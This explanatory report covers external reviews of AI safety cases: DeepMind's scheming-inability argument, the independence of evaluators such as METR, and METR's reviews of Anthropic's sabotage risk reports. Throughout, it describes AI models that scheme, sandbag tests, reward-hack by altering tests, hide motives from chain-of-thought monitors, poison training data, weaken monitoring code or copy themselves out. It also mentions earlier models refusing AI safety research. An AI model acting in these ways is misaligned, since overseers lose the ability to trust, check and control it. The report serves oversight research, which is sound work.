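In Google's own tests, the conclusion has held for longer than the four months. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and Google found no consistent improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports a less reassuring result, "a notable increase in scheming-related reasoning" in Gemini 3 models. This finding is about the models' tendencies rather than their abilities, so it does not contradict the inability argument, but it makes it more important that the argument is right.

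### Looking for hazards

In older industries, a safety case comes with a hazard log, which records each hazard with its causes, consequences and severity. Engineers also set a numerical target for the risk and trace each safety requirement to a test. DeepMind described its three kinds of sabotage in prose and did not argue that it had found every important hazard. The reviewers therefore worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur. They recommend that reviewers always do this before reading the developer's list, so that they don't overlook the same hazards as the developer.

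They developed four routes to harm. In the first, a misaligned model helps write the company's monitoring or testing software and weakens it, and a more capable successor exploits the weakness. In the second, which doesn't require misalignment, staff hand over so much work to models that they no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice when something goes wrong. In the third, a misaligned model causes the harm directly. The fourth starts when an employee gives a model too much access or turns off a confirmation step to save time.

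In one of their examples of the fourth route, a coding assistant changes the settings of a cloud service. A colleague approves the change without seeing the danger, and the service later fails under a normal load, as do the payment firms, airlines and hospitals that depend on it. The assistant needs only the ability to write code. This could happen even if all 16 of DeepMind's tests were accurate.

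How much that counts against DeepMind depends on which claim it is defending. The example undermines the broad claim that the model could not cause severe harm, but not the narrower claim about scheming, because an accident of this kind is not scheming. The first and third routes are more directly relevant to scheming. The reviewers judged how plausible each route was by discussing it, without data on how often such things happen.

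The hazard analysis determines the case's criticality, meaning how much rigour it needs. The reviewers judged this by the three factors that car makers use: how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it and how well anyone could control it. They put severity at the highest level, since the case is about severe harm. They called exposure substantial even if only DeepMind's staff used the model, because of what those staff build. They could not assume good control, because a scheming model would by definition be hard to catch. In a car or an aircraft, this combination would require a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets, several kinds of independent evidence and an independent assessment. DeepMind had published no assessment of criticality, and its case fell well short of that level. Barrett and colleagues add that this is true of the whole field.

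### Testing the reasoning

Reviewers check the form of the argument before its content. In DeepMind's diagram, they found undefined terms, steps without a side-claim to justify them, and evidence attached directly to claims with no explanation of why it supported them. Two reviewers then each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and afterwards criticised each other's work.

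The reviewers published a list of 20 defeaters. Ten were their own, and DeepMind had already raised the other ten in its paper. For instance, DeepMind had noted that a model might act too fast for human overseers, and that a company might save money by watching its models less closely than its staff. It had also noted that few people took the tests for comparison, and that their results were noisy.

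DeepMind's reasoning is logically valid. If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, and the model lacks one, the model cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers mainly objected to the first premise. A model with great stealth but no situational awareness might be told what it needs to know. One with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their checks, or might have no need to hide because it finds people who approve of what it is doing. If either ability can be dangerous alone, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both.

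The reviewers' version would be a much harder case to make because it needs both sets of tests to be right. In DeepMind's version, the conclusion still follows from one set if the other is misleading.

Under Assurance 2.0, a reviewer also checks that the argument meets the conditions of any published theory it uses. DeepMind's argument used none, but the reviewers treated its first premise as a theory and tested it in two ways.

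The reviewers first looked for counter-examples to the claim DeepMind had used to support the premise, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. In both cases the ordinary checks failed, so somebody with access to a powerful system could cause severe harm without any skill at concealment.

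CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events disprove the claim as DeepMind worded it, but they were accidents, so they do not show that a saboteur could rely on such a change getting through. However, a model that submits thousands of changes might not need to rely on any one of them, which weakens the case for requiring the stealth of a top human.

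Second, the reviewers read the literature that DeepMind had cited. DeepMind had labelled its support for the role of situational awareness as expert consensus and cited two works. The reviewers found that one supports the idea that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but does not establish how much. The other also discusses ways AI systems can go wrong without situational awareness. DeepMind had labelled its support for the claim about human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph that they called an "intuitive analogy".

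### Weighing the tests

The second premise depends on test results, and the reviewers check three things about them. The first is whether the tests measure the right thing. A stealth test is poor if a model can fail it through bad planning. The second is whether the results are robust, so that a low score reflects what the model can do rather than a weak attempt, a badly written prompt or a handful of human competitors. The third is whether the results carry over to real use, where the model has tools, memory and more time.

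For each claim, the reviewers asked Good's question, whether the evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words rather than numbers because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap too much to count as independent.

| Question | Support from the stealth tests | Support from the situational awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tests measure the right thing? | Moderate | Weak |
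| Did the model really do poorly on them? | Moderate | Moderate |
| Does the model lack the ability in real use? | Weak | Weak |

So the tests moderately support the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the broad claims that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. DeepMind's safety case requires at least one of the broad claims to be true.

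Two stealth tests provided most of the support for DeepMind's claim. In one, the model has to do something forbidden and then remove the traces. In the other, it has to word prohibited content so that a monitoring program does not catch it. A model with the stealth of a top human should do well on both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. The customer support test provided less support, because a model could also do badly at it by planning poorly. The reviewers counted two of the five tests as weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, models pushed a person towards a bad decision without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time, but the reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth.

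Barrett and colleagues counted about three distinct tests among the 11 for situational awareness, because in nine of them the model has to realise that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. Most of the 11 took place in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over weeks of stored notes. The tests also measured only what the model did, so a model that noticed the limit in the configuration file but left it unchanged would get the same score as one that never noticed.

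A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind had listed this as a possible weakness, but according to the reviewers it took no steps to rule it out. The argument is circular, because a model with no situational awareness could not sandbag, but the low scores that are supposed to show it has none are the same scores that sandbagging would produce. The behaviour of later models gives the worry some basis, since *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gemini models correctly recognising that a scenario was an evaluation. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" its own section in the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

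The two reviewers who weighed the evidence said the exercise made them examine it from several angles, but that the ratings were "not directly useful". They recommend the exercise only if there is time.

### Residual doubts and counter-cases

After collecting the doubts, a reviewer checks how the developer handled each one. In a finished case, the developer has either answered each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, which means that somebody has assessed the risk, told the people affected by the decision and agreed to bear it. DeepMind called its own list of defeaters important but said that its conclusion would still hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind found the remaining risks acceptable, though DeepMind had not estimated them or explained why anyone should accept them.

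DeepMind also did not identify who had accepted them. The paper lists individual researchers as its authors. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a company be the author of any safety case on which it bases a deployment decision, since it takes responsibility for the release. This would also make criticism less personal.

A reviewer normally then asks how confident the developer is in the top-level claim and which parts it considers weakest. The reviewers skipped this step because a confidence figure means little while the logic has gaps and the defeaters remain unresolved.

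The reviewers organized their strongest doubts into three counter-cases. In each, they argue that the safety case has not established its conclusion. Showing this is much easier than showing that the model will cause severe harm.

The first counter-case combines six objections to relying on tests. Several are the problems with sandbagging and narrow tests described above. The most general, which aircraft makers also face, is that testing a system from the outside cannot on its own show a failure probability as low as one in a billion. DeepMind had set no numerical target, so that figure may not apply to its model, but the objection holds for any target far below what a few dozen or a few hundred test runs can measure. The reviewers also point out that tests of stealth will stop working once a model is stealthy enough to defeat them, and DeepMind had no way to tell when that had happened.

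The second concerns human oversight, and it weakens this argument the most. DeepMind requires the stealth of a top human on the grounds that people will watch AI models at least as well as companies watch their staff. The paper does not say who would review the model's work, how quickly anyone could intervene or who could shut it down. AI models are also harder to oversee than employees because they work faster, they produce more than people can read, and thousands of copies may share the same flaw. Overseers get tired, come to trust a system that is usually right, and approve things under time pressure. If the company also uses its models to write the software that monitors them, the oversight is no longer independent of the models.

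The third counter-case is that DeepMind assessed only the product. Its tests do not show that the company controls updates to the model after testing, that the testing software is sound, that managers would put safety ahead of a launch date, or that the people running the tests are competent. The aviation, nuclear power and medical device industries all require this kind of evidence alongside product tests. The objection is not specific to Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it would apply to almost any safety case that consists of tests of a finished model. Feakins and colleagues made a similar complaint about the field as a whole.

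### What a reviewer leaves to others

Reviewers do not normally rerun every test. Barrett and colleagues worked from published documents. They would like trusted reviewers to be able to run tests themselves and see whether the results change under different instructions. They also think a worthwhile review is possible without access to the model if the developer provides the full test design, typical logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the safeguards were running in the setting the case describes. Where details have to stay secret, they want the developer to say that the evidence exists and explain its role in the argument.

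In their report, reviewers list the remaining doubts and recommend whether to treat the argument as valid. They do not certify the product, and the decision-maker is free to disagree with their recommendation.

A reviewer should not have to write the missing parts of a safety case, but doing so took up much of the time in this review. The reviewers' only contact with DeepMind was to get some clarification of the top-level claim before they started and to give DeepMind a chance to comment on a draft near the end. METR, a research group, had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports. Barrett and colleagues write that with such contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for a system description and a hazard analysis before continuing. DeepMind may have had these documents and not published them, so the review can establish only that they are missing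 from the public case.

The reviewers conclude that their work shows the value of external review. Their evidence is the list of problems they found, but half of the defeaters on that list came from DeepMind itself. They do not report that DeepMind changed anything as a result, and no second team reviewed the same case to test whether it would reach the same verdicts. One reviewer also helped invent the method they were trying out. Still, readers can check the main findings against DeepMind's paper, and several, such as the undefined terms and the nine near-identical tests, do not depend on the method.

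The four person-months covered a single round, in which the reviewers responded to a finished paper and DeepMind did not have to answer. A full review would also include the developer's replies, new evidence and another look by the reviewers. Barrett and colleagues do not know how many rounds that would take, or whether reviewers could work fast enough for companies under commercial pressure to release new models quickly. They suggest that reviewers may have to start while the developer is still building the system.

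## Who reviews safety cases for AI systems, and how independent are they?

An AI company usually decides who reviews its safety case and what they see, because the evidence reviewers want is inside the company. The people who reviewed DeepMind's argument needed no permission because they worked from published papers.

### Five kinds of reviewer

A developer's own staff are often the first to review a safety case. At Anthropic, the Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the company's 2025 report on the risk that its Claude models would sabotage work. Internal reviewers can see almost everything and object early, but they work for the company that wants to release the model, and its leaders can overrule them.

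Nonprofit evaluators work outside the company. METR, the best known, separated from the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, in 2023. It measures what AI models can do by themselves and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It sees what a company agrees to show it and cannot stop a release. It may even need permission to discuss tests with other evaluators. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mentions that Anthropic allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4.

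Government institutes such as AISI in Britain test models by agreement with the companies. Their officials can draw on secret knowledge, for example about weapons, that nonprofits lack. AISI has no legal power to block a model, but its tests can turn up behaviour that the developer then has to explain. In a passage from its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by METR (2026), Anthropic noted that earlier models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in AISI's tests.

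In older industries, commercial assessors are often certification firms or safety consultancies. For frontier AI, the main example is Accenture, a consulting company that agreed in September 2026 to evaluate Anthropic's models.

Regulators are the only reviewers with legal power over a release. The Health and Safety Executive has similar power over offshore platforms. The nearest equivalent for general-purpose AI is the European AI Office, which can demand documents and access to a model, and can require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. A regulator with these powers may still lack technical expertise, and the office gets technical help from METR.

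### How engineering standards grade independence

Engineers have long accepted that a reviewer doesn't always have to come from outside the organization. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, sets how independent the assessor must be based on the worst accident the system could cause.

| Worst likely accident | Least independent assessor allowed | If the system is new or complex |
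|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | A separate person | A separate person |
| One death, or serious permanent injuries | A separate person | A separate department |
| Several deaths | A separate department | A separate organisation |
| Very many deaths | A separate organisation | A separate organisation |

A wrong dose from the pharmacy chain's chatbot could kill a customer. Because the technology is new and the chain has little experience with it, someone from another department should assess the safety case. A frontier model that might contribute to thousands of deaths falls in the bottom row of the table.

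Even there, the assessor does not have to work for another company. IEC 61508 lets a large firm use its own unit if that unit has separate management and resources and the right skills. An AI company could try to qualify this way, but its safety team would have to be separate from the people who build and sell the model.

ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has a similar scale. At the lower levels, the reviewer can be anyone other than the author, or must come from a team with a different manager. For the most dangerous systems, the assessor must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. Car makers choose the level using the same three factors that Barrett's team used to judge the criticality of DeepMind's case. The team's answers would put that case at or near the top of the scale. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving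 vehicles, calls for an independent assessor as well as the developer's own checks, but the assessor may be an employee of the developer.

These rules mostly concern who manages the assessor. A nonprofit with its own board would satisfy them easily and could still depend on the developer in other ways. Four further questions test for that:

- Money: does the reviewer's income depend on the developer, or on people who profit from it?
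- Access: can the reviewer see what the developer's own staff see?
- Publication: can the reviewer publish an unwelcome conclusion, along with the evidence for it?
- Power: can the reviewer, or anyone who has to listen to the reviewer, stop a release?

METR's work with Anthropic is a good case to try them on, because METR describes the terms in each review.

### Money

METR does not take cash from AI companies for its reviews, but it does accept free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell a model's output. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because these tokens are worth millions of dollars.

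Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR separated. METR seems to have mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

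METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

The comparison with financial auditors is less one-sided than Gyges makes it. METR refuses cash payment, which financial auditors accept from the companies they audit. METR also reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive without Anthropic's tokens. But accountants follow stricter rules on personal ties, and raising more money would not help METR with those. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, which would be cheap compared with the sums involved.

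METR has given the best evidence that good relations with AI companies matter to its work. In early 2026 it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how the need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. METR seldom pushed back on redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor very relevant to the risk. It stands by its conclusions. METR made these choices partly to keep the companies' goodwill, although any careful reviewer would leave out such a claim.

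### Access

For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft of its report, the internal team's review, and samples of raw test data. They talked in a shared Slack channel. METR also asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability.

METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by publication. It found no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model.

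One answer on the checklist did change. It concerned the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Reviewers rely on this reasoning to spot bad intentions, but a model may learn to hide them if developers reward or punish what it writes there. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR learned of this evidence only because Anthropic investigated and reported the result honestly.

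Access grew during 2026. For the exercise with four companies, METR tested each company's most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. In March, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one staff member attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. But in its spring review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR still received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with five employees whose survey answers implied that the model might soon replace a junior researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raises the possibility that such follow-ups push people towards safer answers. METR saw no sign that this had happened, but it had not read the conversations themselves.

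On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees now have desks and computers at the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they can use much the same internal tools as the Anthropic staff who assess risk. In principle, they no longer need to request documents and wait for someone to choose what to send.

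A month before the announcement, Gyges argued that METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic has thousands. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* reproduces a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to keep up with developers' safety claims.

Six evaluators can examine a particular argument in depth. The review of DeepMind's argument took about four person-months, and six people working on nothing else could put in that much work in about three weeks. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Six people cannot monitor all of that at a company of thousands, so at best they can check samples and follow up on what looks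 wrong.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, raised a different problem in the August 2026 essay "Safety Cases We Can Check Together": people outside the company cannot confirm which system the reviewers tested. A company might give evaluators one version of a model and release another, or use the same model internally with better tools.

Reviewers would need to know more than the model's name. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that the software around a model, called a harness, can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reported. Solaiman added that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, which companies such as Anthropic keep secret.

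METR had tried to address part of this in its 2025 checklist by asking Anthropic to confirm that METR's access was enough to bring out performance close to the best the company had seen, and that the model had no abilities that required undisclosed tools. Embedded evaluators can go further by comparing the tested system with the one employees use. Everyone else still has to trust METR's account, so the new access only partly answers Tang's objection.

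Giving evaluators more access also makes them a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its computer systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Companies can reasonably ask how well an evaluator protects their secrets before they share more.

### Publication

Anthropic's control over what METR may publish has changed more than once.

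| METR's reviews | What Anthropic could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Read the text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement; it changed nothing | That this check had taken place |
| March and May 2026 | Block publication, or redact sensitive details | That it was doing the review, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
| After 15 October 2026 | Redact, but not block | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether METR's findings depended on it |

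In 2025, METR and Anthropic had only an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and would not try to approve METR's conclusions. In the spring 2026 reviews, METR explicitly said that Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, which Anthropic did not use. Anthropic made one redaction in March, which led METR to reword a minor point about how the company trained its models, and none in May.

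A veto can influence a reviewer even if it is never used, because the reviewer knows which conclusions might provoke it. But METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed and asked why if the review had never appeared.

The exercise with four companies had the opposite terms. No company could block the public report, but each could drop out without explanation at any point before it approved the use of its private information. METR calls this a "silent exit". A company that disliked where the work was heading could have left without the public knowing it had taken part.

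Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It can require redactions in categories of sensitive information that the two sides fixed in advance. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of these categories, so it could interpret them broadly.

Three weeks later, METR published its first large assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR also described Anthropic's redaction rights more broadly than the October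 reports had, as covering "any non-public information". Either the agreed categories are very wide, or this assessment had its own terms.

The redactions may well be justified. Details of how a company speeds up AI research are valuable to its competitors, and spreading them could increase the danger that METR was assessing. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Anthropic also allowed METR to publish an unwelcome conclusion. On the same day, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds by mid-July.

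But the redactions weaken the best reply to METR's critics. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could judge whether the evaluators had reasoned well, and tell which were competent and which were too friendly with the companies. On this view, METR's friendships matter less because its work is open to inspection, but in November readers could not inspect most of the evidence that mattered.

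### Power to stop a release

METR cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model or using it internally. Anthropic invited METR in and, Gyges argues, can send it away again, which gives an evaluator a reason to be agreeable.

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot opt out of legally required oversight. The evaluators resemble bank examiners in where they work and what they can see, but they lack the examiners' legal authority. Gyges considers this the least of METR's problems and its close ties to Anthropic the most serious.

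METR has not always wanted the role that critics say it cannot fill. In a statement excerpted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. It said that nobody should consider it to have audited either model and that it had not meant to claim it provided meaningful oversight. Cotra still doubts that verification is the right job for now, arguing that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so outside investigators would do more good by producing new evidence.

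A reviewer can be useful without a veto. In British defence projects, the independent safety auditor only advises, but an official has to sign the safety case report and answer for the risk. Anthropic wrote the risk report and also decides what to do about METR's criticism. This arrangement lacks a decision-maker outside the company who has to take the review into account.

### SecureBio and Accenture

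Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators in October, and said it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent engineered pandemics, can judge biological risks that a general evaluator such as METR may not be equipped to assess. In its spring review of automated research, METR wrote that it lacked expertise in chemical and biological weapons.

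The work with Accenture is much larger. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead it. The work will include attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, enough to hire far more people than METR has, which could address Gyges's complaint about staffing.

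It does less for financial independence. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a reason to want its customers to trust the leading models. If part of Anthropic's billion pays for Accenture's evaluations, Accenture will also have a reason to please Anthropic. Financial auditors manage the same problem with licensing, legal liability and conflict-of-interest rules. Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluators have no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report, and no settled funding system.

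### A standards body and the White House accord

Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Unless such a pledge also sets the terms of the review, a company can still choose its reviewer and negotiate over access and redactions.

A shared standards body could make some of those choices instead of individual companies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. By mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

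FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, is a counter-example to Gyges's claim that societies mostly allow self-regulation in entertainment, where government control would threaten free speech. Brokers fund FINRA jointly, so no single firm controls its income, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. But the law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency supervises FINRA. A voluntary body for AI would have the same shared funding but lack FINRA's power, because a company that failed a test could leave.

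Other proposals would change who does the reviewing. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require the leading companies to host outside evaluators. Elon Musk wants American and Chinese AI companies to test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the expertise and no wish to go easy on one another, but they would also gain from delaying a competitor, and few companies would give them the access that METR has.

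Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants standards for measurement, ways to tell affected outsiders when a model fails a check, a clear division of responsibilities and a duty to fix what evaluators find. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

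## What have reviews of AI companies' safety arguments found?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports. In four, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low but doubted parts of the reasoning or evidence. In the other, it wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

In these reviews, METR assesses whether the written argument holds, as the team that reviewed DeepMind's argument did. It also says whether it believes the conclusion, and it can base that judgment on anything it knows about AI models, including its own test results. It can therefore accept a conclusion and still find the argument for it weak.

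### Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025

Anthropic's policy committed it to writing an "affirmative case" about misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) once its models passed a certain level of capability. None had done so by 2025, but Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a trial version of such a case in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They called it a risk report because they were describing the level of risk they thought existed, rather than arguing that Anthropic had met a level fixed in advance.

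They assessed the risk of sabotage, which they defined as misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. They examined nine ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe. It could do deliberately poor work on safety research in general, sabotage particular safety projects, plant hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use, or poison later models' training data. It could leak Anthropic's secrets, copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also sabotage research at another large AI developer or decisions in a major government.

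Three general claims counted against all nine pathways:

1. Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone told it to.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

The first two are inability arguments and the third is a trustworthiness argument. Bowman and colleagues did not think the three arguments were enough by themselves, so they also examined the safeguards and other obstacles on each pathway.

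METR rated 16 claims in the report. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, the second and third general claims. It used material Anthropic had shared and its own earlier measurements of the length of tasks Claude models could complete.

METR's main disagreement was over the word "complex". Anthropic had argued that a model with bad motives would need to work out how to hide them, and that Opus 4 could not do this without leaving traces in its chain of thought. METR replied that hiding a motive might be simple. During training, a model could learn to leave such thoughts out by habit, much as a person acts on instinct, without a plan. Recognising a test might be just as easy. Such a model would behave well whenever Anthropic tested its alignment and leave no written sign of why. Anthropic relied heavily on those tests for its third claim.

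METR also described how training might produce a model like this. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, and some models learn to get the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a program might alter the test that checks it. Anthropic penalised the cheating it caught, which could have taught the model to cheat more carefully. As evidence against this, Anthropic cited that mentions of cheating in the chain of thought had declined at the same rate as cheating in the code. Anthropic reasoned that the mentions would have declined faster if the model were learning to hide its cheating. METR thought it was unclear which should decline faster, so it considered the equal rates weak evidence.

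Anthropic had also tested its auditors on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw, and the auditors found it. METR was not surprised, because the flaw was broad, common and easy to trigger. It wanted to know whether the auditors would find a rare or subtle one.

METR still judged the evidence as a whole rigorous enough to support the conclusion that the risk was low. It thought instinctive concealment was unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

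Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version are new, so Anthropic dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. Two of the three significant issues concern hidden motives and the recognition of tests. The third is that Anthropic did not explain how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. METR thought that current models might be able to poison training data, for example, at a company that took no precautions.

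### The assurance checklist

METR could not inspect Anthropic's whole training process, so it listed the assumptions its assessment depended on and asked whether Anthropic could confirm each one. It had done the same with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5. METR has published the questions but not Anthropic's answers. The table paraphrases the main assumptions and explains why each matters.

| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | What could follow if it were false |
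|---|---|
| Nobody trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities that Anthropic's policy tracks | The model would look less capable than it could easily become |
| METR knows about any unusual tools or techniques that make the model more capable | Staff could get more out of the model than METR's assessment allows for |
| The model does not do an especially large amount of computation between one visible token and the next | It could plan without writing anything down |
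| Nobody directly rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought | Innocent-looking reasoning might be a product of training |
| Nobody saw the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and monitoring would have caught it | Low test scores would say little about ability |
| Researchers know nothing else that is essential for judging how dangerous the model could be | METR might have missed the most important evidence |

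A checklist like this makes omissions harder, because a company that wants to hide an awkward fact would have to confirm a false assumption rather than just leave the fact out of its report. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR interviewed only one employee, which was a weak check on the answers because one person is unlikely to know about every item.

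The checklist proved useful when METR's follow-up led Anthropic to correct its answer about training pressure on the chain of thought. The correction strengthened METR's main objection, because a model trained under such pressure is more likely to have learned to leave things out of its chain of thought. Anthropic later described how it had dealt with the problem in three models in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. Bowman and colleagues report that working with METR and the internal review team led to changes in training meant to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

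The same episode shows that the method is limited because a company can confirm only what it knows. Anthropic did not know that its first answer might be wrong until METR asked for details.

### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

In its next sabotage report, Anthropic assessed a more capable model and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It dropped leaks from the list of pathways, leaving eight, and made four general claims. First, its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals. Second, its alignment assessment, which combined simulated scenarios, monitoring, outside tests and study of the model's internal workings, had found no evidence of such goals. Third, the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment. Fourth, limits on the model's planning and hidden reasoning made it very hard for the model to do anything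 ambitious and harmful under Anthropic's safeguards.

The value of the alignment assessment depends on the claim about hiding, because a model that could conceal its goals would pass whether or not it was safe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR accepted that the assessment had found nothing, but marked its agreement with the claim about hiding as "Uncertain", a mark it gave to none of the other 14 claims it rated.

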